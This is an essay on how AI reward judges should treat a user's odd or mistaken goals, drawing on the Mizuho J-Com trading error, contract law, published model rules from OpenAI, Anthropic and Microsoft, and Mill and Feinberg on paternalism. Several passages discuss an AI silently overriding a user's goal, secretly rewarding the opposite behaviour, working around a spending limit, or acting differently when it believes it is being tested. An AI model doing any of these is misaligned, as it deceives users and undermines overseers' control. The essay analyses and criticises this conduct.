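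Neither question will reveal that a goal is ill-considered. The woman who refuses every first offer would choose to refuse and could give a reason, so the question would also need to include the consequence of refusing.

### Why people approve without reading

The calculations so far assume that answers are always right. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies when a personalised agent should accept an apparent change in its user's preferences, allows answers to be wrong at a fixed rate. If 10% of answers in the building game were wrong, asking would earn 3 points instead of 5, and guessing would be the better choice once the guess was more than 65% likely to be right, instead of 75%.

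Many wrong answers probably come from people who click "yes" without reading the question. In the earlier example, 1,470 of 100,000 users write "reject any offer above 40%", and only 475 of them mean it. Suppose the judge asks each of them to confirm the rule. All 475 say yes, but 60% of the other 995 (597 users) also say yes without reading the question. Only 44% of the users who confirm the rule mean it, compared with 32% of all those who wrote it. If only 5% of the 995 click yes without reading, about 90% of the users who confirm the rule mean it.

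Clicking through warnings without reading them can be a sensible habit. Suppose that confirming a mistake is 20 times as bad for a user as the effort of reading a warning properly. Reading is then worthwhile only if more than one warning in 20 catches a real mistake. If a judge makes users confirm every slightly unusual goal, most of its warnings will be false alarms, and users will learn to say yes without reading. They will then probably say yes to the warning that matters, like the trader in the next section who dismissed a warning about his order.

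A needless question therefore takes a few seconds to answer and also makes later answers less reliable. *Build What I Mean* deducts a fixed 5 points per question, which doesn't account for the second effect. In *PersonaCUABench*, more than half of the agents' questions were about things the user had already said, which could easily train people to stop reading the questions.

Gabriel and Steele point out that DWIM would have been much less useful if its corrections had been temporary, because nobody wants to approve the same correction every day. A reward judge could likewise store the user's answer next to the goal, so she never has to confirm the same odd rule twice. It would have to ask again if she edited the rule, because the old answer doesn't show that she meant the new wording.

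Treating silence as a yes, as DWIM did, would be riskier when the question is about an unusual goal. It worked for spelling because the closest word was usually the right one and the user could undo the change. A user who ignores such a question has given no evidence either way. If training hasn't started, the judge can wait for an answer, and the only downside is the delay.

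## A mistyped share order and who paid for it

When a machine carries out a mistaken order, somebody has to bear the loss. The reward experiments don't show who should, but Japanese courts and regulators had to decide after a typing error in December 2005.

Shares in J-Com, a temporary staffing company, first traded on the Tokyo Stock Exchange on 8 December. A client asked the broker Mizuho Securities to sell one share at 610,000 yen. A Mizuho employee instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at 1 yen each. Only 14,500 J-Com shares existed, so the order was for 42 times that number.

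### A warning about the price

The employee's screen showed the warning "Beyond price limit". According to SOFTIC (2013), a Japanese software-law centre that summarised the later appeal, the employee noticed it but pressed Enter twice to ignore it, without checking what it meant. A Mizuho spokesman explained in The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Data entry error behind stock order snafu for Mizuho Securities* (2005) that the warning "shows up from time to time".

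The warning covered only the price, but the mistyped quantity did more damage. An order to sell at 1 yen means 1 yen or more, and buyers were already offering 672,000. The exchange also had a rule for extreme prices, which it described in *To all investors and concerned parties concerning the stock*. Once the first trade set the opening price at 672,000 yen, the day's prices had to stay within 100,000 yen of it. The system moved any order outside that range to the nearest limit, so it changed Mizuho's price from 1 yen to 572,000.

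The exchange had no such rule for impossible quantities. An official told the Nikkei newspapers that capping the number of shares per order would have slowed the system down. Their reports begin with The Nihon Keizai Shimbun's *TSE Mulls Emergency Steps To Prevent Turmoil After Mizuho Sec Blunder* (2005).

A check on the order's total value could have missed the mistake too. At 1 yen each, 610,000 shares come to 610,000 yen, which is what the client's single share was worth. At J-Com's offering price, the same order was worth about 372 billion yen. In an interim report on preventing such errors, the Japan Securities Dealers Association (2006) advised brokers to calculate an order's value from the market price, or the offering price for a new share, not the price typed into the order.

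UBS Warburg had made the same mistake four years earlier, in 2001. It tried to sell 16 shares in the advertising company Dentsu at 610,000 yen each on their first day of trading, but entered 610,000 shares at 16 yen. Its staff also overlooked a warning on the screen. Brokers could already block such orders because major trading systems, including the one Mizuho used, offered limits on order size, according to *Lessons learned*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net.

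### Why Mizuho couldn't cancel

A colleague spotted the mistake and tried to cancel the order 85 seconds after it went in. The exchange's system replied that the order was already complete, although it had sold only 1,822 of the 610,000 shares.

According to SOFTIC's summary, when an order set off the first trade in a new share and the system also moved its price to the limit, the system stored a marker to show that part of the order might remain unsold. It erased the marker after the first round of trades. When a cancellation arrived later, the system found no marker and treated the order as having nothing left to cancel. Fujitsu, which built the system, had introduced the fault in 2000 while repairing another one. The exchange at first blamed Mizuho for entering the wrong price in its cancellation, and later apologised for saying so.

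The exchange's staff saw the order within seconds and suspected a mistake, because it was far above the 5,000-share threshold for checking orders. According to Sumida (2014), who translated the High Court's judgment into German, they phoned Mizuho, first with the wrong stock code and then with the right one, and waited for Mizuho to cancel. One of them suggested halting trade in J-Com, but colleagues objected that this would deprive other investors of a chance to trade. By 9:33, less than six minutes after the order, buyers had bought 43,535 shares, three times as many as existed.

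Mizuho finally decided to buy up its own order. Its terminal had a limit to guard against mistakes, which blocked the first large purchase and delayed the fix. An employee switched to a terminal without a limit and cleared the order at 9:37:17. Eight seconds later, the official in charge at the exchange decided to halt trading.

### Who lost and who gained

Mizuho bought 467,688 of the shares itself, which left about 142,000 with other buyers. It recovered some of these, but it could never deliver the last 96,000 or so, because J-Com had issued only 14,500. The clearing house let it pay cash instead, at 912,000 yen a share according to Euromoney. Assuming Mizuho had sold all of those 96,000 shares at 572,000 yen, it lost 340,000 yen on each, or about 33 billion yen. Its total loss was more than 40 billion yen, roughly $340 million.

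UBS, which had made its own reversed order four years earlier, gained the most, about 12 billion yen. Many buyers knew what had happened. Investors on message boards guessed that a broker had made a mistake and would have to buy the shares back at a higher price, so they bought as many as they could. After a minister criticised firms that had profited, the dealers' association asked them to pay their gains into a fund that protects investors. UBS and five others said they would return the money, while some smaller brokers objected that they had broken no law.

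People who had never traded J-Com also lost money. Mizuho didn't identify itself until the market had closed, so investors sold shares in brokers generally, and the Nikkei average had its third-largest fall of the year.

### How the courts divided the loss

Mizuho sued the exchange for 41.5 billion yen. The exchange's rules made it liable only for deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence. The Tokyo High Court decided in 2013 that gross negligence requires a harm that was easy to foresee and avoid.

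The software fault didn't meet that test. It had caused no trouble for five years and appeared only under an unusual combination of conditions, and the experts disagreed about how easily Fujitsu could have found it. The court warned against judging with hindsight. But the failure to halt trading did meet it, because by 9:33:30 the staff could easily have seen that buyers had bought far more shares than anyone could deliver. A halt took about a minute, so the court held that trading should have stopped by 9:35.

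The exchange therefore owed nothing for losses before 9:35. It owed only 70% of later losses because Mizuho had mixed up the two numbers, had no limit on the number of shares in an order, and required no second check when a warning appeared. The award was about 10.7 billion yen, including 0.2 billion for legal fees. The other 10.5 billion is 70% of about 15 billion, so the court split only about 15 billion of the 41.5 billion yen that Mizuho claimed. The exchange paid about a quarter of the claim, before interest, and Mizuho bore the rest. The Supreme Court rejected both sides' appeals in 2015, nearly ten years after the order (Mizuho Securities, 2015).

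Senzu (2013), commenting on an earlier judgment with the same 30/70 split, thought Mizuho should have borne more of the loss. Senzu compared Mizuho to a householder who starts a fire through gross carelessness and then complains only that the firefighters were slow. The comparison fits the first seven minutes well, but the courts had already left Mizuho with all of that loss. After 9:35, the exchange could have stopped the damage with one decision, and by then Mizuho had been trying to cancel for over five minutes. Sumida makes the more specific complaint that the High Court never made clear why the duty to halt began at 9:35.

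### Refusing odd orders and undoing odd trades

The dealers' association wanted brokers to set two limits on order size. The broker's system should refuse any order above the hard limit, which almost no genuine order reaches. Genuine orders occasionally exceed the lower, soft limit, so a manager should be able to approve them. The association also asked exchanges to refuse orders for more than 30% of a company's listed shares, and to check with the broker about any order above 5%. For J-Com, those limits would have been 4,350 and 725 shares. The exchange would have refused the order for 610,000 shares, but an investor who really wanted to sell 1,000 could still have done so after a phone call.

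US stock exchanges can also cancel a trade afterwards if its price was "clearly erroneous". They compare it with a reference price, usually that of the last trade before it, and cancel only if the gap reaches a set percentage. These are the standard thresholds for a single stock under the rules as amended in 2022:

| Reference price | Regular trading hours | Outside regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
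| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |

Since the 2022 amendment, exchanges have mostly let regular-hours trades stand if automatic price bands were in force, because the bands already block trades far from recent prices. The percentages therefore matter mainly in the early morning and evening, and in the few cases where no band applies.

Suppose a share last traded at $40, and that evening a woman sells 1,000 shares at $35 because she doesn't want to hold them overnight. The threshold is 10% of $40, or $4, so an exchange can review any sale at $36 or less. Twenty minutes later the company announces bad results and the price drops to $28. Within the 30 minutes normally allowed, the buyer asks the exchange to cancel the trade. If the exchange agrees, the woman gets back shares worth $28,000 in place of her $35,000, so a rule meant for mistakes has lost her $7,000 on a sale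 she intended to make.

Officials can consider other facts, such as news about the company, so she might keep her money. But the percentage measures only how unusual her price was, which is weak evidence of whether she meant it. Exchanges use it anyway because they have to decide quickly, before people make more trades that depend on the first.

### Mistakes the other side could see

Under contract law, people who sign a contract because of their own mistake normally have to honour it, but what the other side knew can change that. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, makes an exception if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and made the deal materially worse for the mistaken party, and the other side had reason to know of it. The exception doesn't apply if the mistaken party had accepted the risk of being wrong, but ordinary carelessness usually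 doesn't rule it out.

Many buyers of J-Com shares would have had trouble claiming they didn't know the order was a mistake. UBS's Tokyo branch stopped buying when it noticed it had bought more shares than J-Com had issued. But Japan's Civil Code at the time denied relief to anyone whose gross negligence had caused the mistake, and Senzu thinks this would probably have defeated a claim by Mizuho. Since 2020, the code has allowed such a claim if the other side knew of the mistake or failed to notice it through gross negligence.

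The contract rule protects people who intend an extreme price better than the percentages do. The woman who sold at $35 made no mistake, so her sale would stand. But somebody has to prove what the other side knew, which is slow and becomes harder when computers make the trades.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted when a program made a trade. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed an emergency price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another digital currency, for times when it lacked market data. That was about 250 times the market price. A fault on Quoine's trading platform caused other customers' accounts to buy at that price, and Quoine reversed the trades. The majority of the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program and up to the time of the trades. He hadn't known that anyone would buy at that price by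 mistake, so the mistake didn't undo the trades. B2C2 had chosen the extreme price deliberately, but an exchange that judged orders only by how far they were from the market price would have cancelled it.

A reward judge can apply the contract test more easily than a court can, because it often already has the evidence, such as a user's stated reason that conflicts with the rule.

### What a departure should require

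Mizuho's trading system let users insist on an unusual price by pressing Enter twice. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls a requirement like this an altering rule, which he defines in *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012) as a condition that people must meet to replace a legal default with their own terms. Under American sales law, for example, a merchant promises by default that goods are fit for ordinary use. A seller who excludes that promise in writing must do so conspicuously, with wording such as "as is".

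Ayres argues that when lawmakers decide how people can depart from a default, they should weigh the harm from errors as well as the burden of the procedure. People may depart without realising it, and courts may misread what people wanted. A demanding procedure prevents more of these errors, but everyone who means to depart has to go through it. Lawmakers may also make some departures deliberately difficult, to protect third parties or the person departing, though protecting users from goals they actually intend raises separate questions of paternalism.

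Pressing Enter twice was a poor altering rule. It took no effort, but a person could do it just as easily without reading the warning. A manager's approval takes more effort and is much harder to give by accident.

In the bargaining example, 475 of 100,000 users meant "reject any offer above 40%" and 995 wrote it by mistake. Obeying a mistake carried a loss of 4, so if the judge follows everyone's words, the total loss is 995 × 4, or 3,980. Requiring users to write a reason as well would add a loss of 1 for each user who means the rule, but would stop 95% of the mistakes. About 50 mistakes would remain, and the total loss would fall to 475 + 50 × 4, or 675, ignoring the moment it takes to correct a slip.

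The procedure is clearly worth having here, but it shifts most of the loss onto people who made no mistake. They bear 475 of the 675, whereas without the procedure the whole loss falls on the people who made a mistake. If only 100 users had written the rule by mistake, the procedure would raise the total loss from 400 to 495, and nearly all of it would fall on people who had written exactly what they meant.

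### Who pays when a judge misreads a goal

No court has yet divided the loss from a misread reward goal as the Tokyo courts divided Mizuho's, so this analysis relies on analogy. The user is the first to bear the loss from either error. She loses the time and money spent on training and is left with an agent that does the wrong thing. If she doesn't notice, she also suffers the consequences of whatever the agent does next.

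Wrongly following an unusual goal is more likely to harm third parties than wrongly overriding one. If a coding agent obeys a careless request to retry customers' payments, a shop's customers pay twice, just as investors in other brokers lost money because of Mizuho's order. Wrongly overriding a goal can hurt outsiders too, for instance if the goal was a safety precaution. But a default usually reflects what most people find acceptable, so applying it is less likely to surprise them.

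The two errors also spread differently across users. If a judge always follows the goal as written and 1% of goals contain a slip, an ordinary user who trains ten agents can expect 0.1 wrong compliances, and any user could be affected. If the judge always applies its default, a user with an uncommon aim who trains ten agents gets ten wrong overrides. Switching to another company's judge may not help her if it has learned the same default. An average over all users would hide this because few users are like her.

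Her loss is also harder for other people to see. Everyone watching J-Com could tell within minutes that something had gone wrong, because traders had bought more shares than existed. An agent trained on a default looks normal to the user's colleagues and to the developer. The exchange overrode Mizuho's price of 1 yen under a published rule that any broker could look up, but when a judge silently replaces a goal, the user has no such rule to check.

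The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That person then has a reason to take precautions, and nobody wastes effort on more expensive ones. The J-Com judgment fits this idea reasonably well, although the court reasoned from negligence. Mizuho could have prevented the loss at 9:27 by reading one line on a screen. By 9:35 it had run out of easy remedies, while the exchange only had to halt trading.

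Applied to rewards, the same principle assigns the loss from the two errors to different people. The user can prevent most slips by spending a few seconds rereading her goal, so it's reasonable for her to bear the loss from one, at least if the judge had no evidence of it. The developer can most easily prevent a silent override, because the user can't see it happening and the developer can make the judge report it. The developer should therefore bear the loss from an override, which could mean paying to train the agent again. If the judge had good evidence of a slip but the developer gave it no way to flag one, the developer should also share the loss from the slip, as the exchange did.

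The principle works only if the people who are supposed to pay for losses actually do. Suppose each error costs the user 10 and the developer compensates users who complain. Users complain about 95% of wrong compliances but only 10% of wrong overrides, so the developer pays an average of 9.5 for a wrong compliance and 1 for a wrong override. A developer who wants to minimise these payments will follow an odd goal only if the probability that the user meant it exceeds 9.5 ÷ 10.5, or about 90%. The threshold should be 50%, because the two errors harm users equally.

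Compensation would then make the problem worse for people with uncommon aims, because the developer would save money by overriding them. Raising the payment for overrides would help only if somebody could prove that one had happened. Showing the user a record of every departure from the written goal before she accepts the agent would address the cause. If this led users to report 95% of overrides, the developer's threshold would return to 50%.

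## What AI developers' published rules say about odd instructions

A developer can prevent some of these losses by telling its models in advance what to do with an instruction that looks mistaken or unwise. OpenAI and Anthropic have published such rules, which are now in force, and Microsoft has published a draft. All three wrote their rules mainly for models that deal with users, not for judges that score other agents, so applying them to rewards takes some interpretation.

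### Three sets of rules

OpenAI released the current version of its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values behind the rules, starting with faithfulness to human intent. The company treats a person's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that person values. "Ordinarily" leaves room for other evidence, so this is close to how inverse reward design treats a written reward.

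In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text of the Model Spec with the old one. As Mowshowitz describes it, OpenAI wants its model, GPT, to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. GPT should check with users who might not endorse their own request if they thought it over, and should ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. OpenAI warns against following instructions only literally, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

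In OpenAI's example, a user may later regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise the possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The email example is also fairly easy, since the user can quickly dismiss a reminder.

The Spec also contains something like Ayres's altering rules. Users can override some principles only by saying so explicitly, but context alone can override weaker defaults, called guidelines. Users can't change the highest-level rules.

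Anthropic published its current rules for its model Claude on 21 January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one would be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want a different argument, so rewriting the content would be too liberal.

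Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way.

Anthropic's advice on odd instructions is most specific for operators, the companies that build products on Claude. Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one. For example, an airline might tell its customer service model not to discuss the weather. A new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and Claude should give the airline the same benefit of the doubt. Claude should give operators less benefit of the doubt when their instructions are potentially more harmful.

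Claude may decline all or part of a task, but it may not deliver a lower-quality result while pretending to have done its best. This means it may not silently override an instruction, at least when it knows it is departing from the request.

Microsoft's rules are still a proposal. The company wants the 37-page draft to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 14 September 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

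Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail the task rather than work around the rules. For instance, an agent that reaches a spending limit would have to forgo a purchase rather than split the payment in two. This rule covers how to handle an obstacle, not how to interpret a strange request. Anthropic has a similar rule. Askell and colleagues think it is much better for Claude to report that it can't do a task as specified than to subvert a safeguard.

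### An agent that loses politely

Suppose a user asks a model to train a chess agent and reward it for losing politely, but doesn't say why. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, the model should do as he asks. The goal is harmless, his instruction is the best evidence of what he wants, and it's easy to think of a reason, such as giving a discouraged beginner a pleasant opponent. Microsoft's rule about failing the task doesn't apply, because no other rule prevents the model from complying.

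The model still has to interpret the request. An agent that thanks its opponent and resigns on the first move has lost politely, so a very literal judge would give it full reward. A judge that rewarded strong chess with an occasional gracious defeat would be reading the request too liberally. The user most likely wants a real game that the other player wins.

**A likely typing error.** Suppose he also says that the agent should lose in 4 moves. He may have meant 40, but he could also mean 4, because beginners often practise the scholar's mate, a checkmate on the fourth move. The 4 is almost certainly a slip if he mentions that his daughter wants a half-hour game, and almost certainly deliberate if he mentions that she is practising the scholar's mate.

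OpenAI tells GPT to consider such evidence and, if a request is still ambiguous, to cover both possibilities where it can. Offering two versions works for a chatbot but not for a reward judge, because the agent would still learn only one of them. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to find the most plausible interpretation, and to ask the user if the ambiguity is genuine. If no reason is given for the 4, both sets of rules therefore favour asking about it. Neither company gives a figure for how doubtful a model should be before it asks.

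Microsoft's rule about failing doesn't help here, since losing in 4 moves breaks no rule. The priority on human control is perhaps a reason for a model to ask about the instruction, but it doesn't help the model notice that the 4 is unusual.

**Harm only to the user.** In another version, the agent will play under the user's name at a club where the loser of each game pays the winner $5. The user thinks the games are free, so his goal is ill-considered. OpenAI's rules handle this well. Under them, GPT should consider how a user might respond to information he lacks, so it should mention the $5 and leave the decision to him. Anthropic's rules lead to the same answer, since under them Claude should consider the user's wellbeing and the goal behind his request.

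Suppose instead that he knows about the $5 and likes the idea of treating the other members. Askell and colleagues write that if a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should generally err on the side of that person's autonomy. Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's two lead authors, described the general aim in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026): "We like people looking out for us without being paternalistic." OpenAI would also have GPT do as he asks, with at most a warning first.

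The two approaches could lead to different responses if each game cost him $5,000. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh his welfare against his autonomy, and the word "generally" allows exceptions, so a large enough loss could in principle outweigh his wishes. OpenAI's passage on reflection does not include this weighing. GPT can help him think again, but the choice remains his unless one of OpenAI's separate safety boundaries applies.

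**Harm to others.** Suppose the agent plays for a team in an online league, and the user has bet against that team. Losing politely would cheat other gamblers and spoil the season for the rest of the team, none of whom agreed to it. OpenAI asks its models to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Askell and colleagues ask Claude to consider how likely and how severe a harm is, how many people it affects, and whether they consented. A model following either set of rules should refuse.

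Anthropic also gives Claude a few hard constraints that no reason can override, such as never providing meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Fixing a chess match is far less serious, so Claude would have to rely on judgment to refuse.

Microsoft's rule could decide the matter only in this version. If the league bans deliberate losing, and the ban is among the rules the model must respect, the model has to fail the task instead of looking for bad moves that nobody will notice. OpenAI's approach is a little more accommodating, since GPT could offer a safer alternative, such as an agent that deliberately loses practice games. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude would have to refuse openly. It couldn't agree and then secretly reward the agent for winning, even though that would protect everyone the user meant to cheat.

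The difference between these versions isn't always clear. Even in the harmless version, a daughter who doesn't know that the agent loses on purpose will think she plays better than she does. Parents often let their children win, and it would be strange for a model to refuse to do the same. But she could fairly complain if she entered a tournament because of those wins.

### Mill's bridge

Philosophers debated when to stop people from harming themselves long before AI developers wrote rules for models. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge that is certain to fail. Mill argues that if there is no time to warn him, others may pull him back without taking away his liberty, because liberty means doing what you want, and the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

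Mill thinks others may stop the man if he doesn't know about the danger. If he does know, and the bridge is merely risky, they may only warn him, because only he can judge whether crossing is worth it. The exceptions are children and people too delirious, excited or absorbed to think.

The user who thinks the club's games are free is like Mill's man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. Mill allows force only when there is no time to warn the man, and there is nearly always time to warn a user before training. His argument therefore gives little support to overriding a user's goal without telling him. If the judge discovers the $5 charge halfway through a training run while the user is asleep, the closest equivalent to seizing the man is to pause the run until the user wakes up. Rewarding the agent for winning would go further, because it would substitute a goal the user didn't choose.

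Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, turned Mill's idea into a general test in *Harm to Self* (1986). Under what he called soft paternalism, the state may stop people from harming themselves only if their choice is substantially involuntary, or if it must step in briefly to find out whether the choice is voluntary. The test is whether the choice is the person's own, not whether it is wise. Ignorance, coercion and confusion can all make a choice less voluntary.

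The table applies Feinberg's test to the four kinds of odd goal.

| Odd goal | Is it the user's own choice? | What the test allows |
|---|---|---|
| Slip (4 moves instead of 40) | No | Hold off and ask |
| Omission (resigning on move one) | He made no choice on this point | Fill the gap sensibly, or ask |
| Ill-considered goal (he thinks the games are free) | Not fully, because he is mistaken about the facts | Tell him, then follow his decision |
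| Deliberate departure (he wants to treat the members) | Yes | Warn him at most |

Feinberg's test also helps the rule for following or overriding a goal handle ill-considered goals. Suppose 100 users ask for the polite loser at the club, and 80 of them don't know about the $5 charge and would change their minds if they did. All 100 mean what they wrote, so p, the probability that the user meant the goal, is 100%. If p is instead the probability that the user means the goal and isn't seriously mistaken about its consequences, it is 20%, and the model should clearly mention the charge.

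Feinberg wanted stronger evidence that a choice is voluntary when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo. A model could therefore accept a casual "yes, I know" when the user might lose $5 but ask for stronger evidence when he might lose $5,000. But once the choice is clearly the user's own, under soft paternalism no one may stop him for his own good, whatever the amount. On that point, OpenAI's passage on reflection is closer to Feinberg than Anthropic's weighing of welfare against autonomy is.

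One objection is that people also choose badly when they know all the facts. Many smokers know that smoking could kill them, want a long life, and smoke anyway. The philosopher Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that more information won't help such people, because human reasoning fails in predictable ways. She would ban cigarettes because she thinks a ban helps smokers get what they want.

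Defenders of autonomy have two replies. Mill's is partly practical: people usually know their own circumstances and feelings far better than anyone who wants to interfere. This isn't true in every case, and smoking may well be an exception. Feinberg argues that people keep authority over their own lives even when they choose badly, just as a nation keeps sovereignty over its territory even when it governs badly. Anyone who accepts this has to accept that some people will come to serious harm that others could have prevented. Conly thinks that is too much to accept, and evidence about how people choose can't settle the disagreement.

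You can agree with Conly that cigarettes should be banned and still oppose most overrides of an odd goal. Her argument works only if the person who interferes knows what the other person wants and how to get it. Legislators have decades of evidence about smoking, but a judge given the goal "lose politely" has only those two words to go on and no information about who will play against the agent. A cigarette ban is also public, so smokers can campaign against it, whereas nobody can campaign against a silent override.

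Developers have a further reason for restraint. A single model serves a huge number of people, so an overbearing one would frustrate everyone who shares the same uncommon aim. In an essay that predates the October revision, OpenAI says that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

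None of this justifies helping the user who bets against his own team. Mill and Feinberg both treat harm to others separately, and there the consent that matters is that of the people harmed. The model should still refuse, even if the user's choice is fully informed and entirely his own.

### When the model is the judge

Nearly everything these developers recommend requires a conversation: warning the user, asking a question, suggesting something safer or openly declining. A judge that can only return a 1 or a 0 can do none of these. If it declines to score the polite loser and the training program records every refusal as a 0, the agent learns nothing and the user never finds out why.

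OpenAI's rules cover GPT in both ChatGPT and the API, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026). They presumably apply when a developer uses GPT as a reward judge, but the passages on reflection and clarification are written for situations where someone can answer.

One of OpenAI's rules requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless told otherwise, even when a task looks like part of a simulation, training run or evaluation. OpenAI seems to have in mind an agent that might do damage because it thinks it is being tested. But the rule also makes sense for a judge. A judge shouldn't reward match-fixing just because nobody bets on the practice games, since the main effect of its scores is an agent that may later play against real people.

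Anthropic's constitution for Claude comes closest to addressing the judge directly. It says that when Claude helps develop other AI models, Claude should shape them only in directions that fit its instructions and the background intentions of the people it works for, not according to its own views about what training should aim at. Claude should also evaluate other models as instructed, without special leniency. For a reward judge, this counts against imposing a default merely because Claude prefers it. "Background intentions" also gives Claude a reason to doubt the 4 when the user has mentioned a half-hour game. But the passage doesn't explain what to do when the instructions and the background intentions seem to conflict and nobody is available to ask. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised reward model could fall outside it.

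Developers also use these documents as stated goals for their own AI judges. Claude uses Anthropic's constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a test in which a grader model decides whether answers comply with the Model Spec. OpenAI found that grading was more accurate when it added a short rubric for each prompt, although in theory the Spec should be enough. One rubric requires the answer to be a single haiku and nothing else. At least one researcher reviewed every prompt by hand, a check that a user's one-line goal rarely gets.

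There is little evidence on how well models follow these rules, and apparently none on how reward judges handle odd goals. OpenAI admits that its models in actual use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen), and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. According to a set of online notes also titled *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic publishes an evaluation called Constitutional Adherence, which groups the constitution's principles into seven themes. Good marks on such tests would show that a model treats people well, but not that it scores an agent correctly against someone else's goal. Similarly, coding agents that do well with full instructions still miss requirements that users leave out. Microsoft's draft has no track record because the models it is meant to guide are still to come.

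Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on writing model specs for developers who want to fill this gap. They offer some guidance and list eight open problems. But OpenAI's test format would already suit a judge scoring the chess agent that loses in four moves. A one-line rubric could require a full reward if the user mentioned the scholar's mate and a warning if he mentioned a half-hour game.
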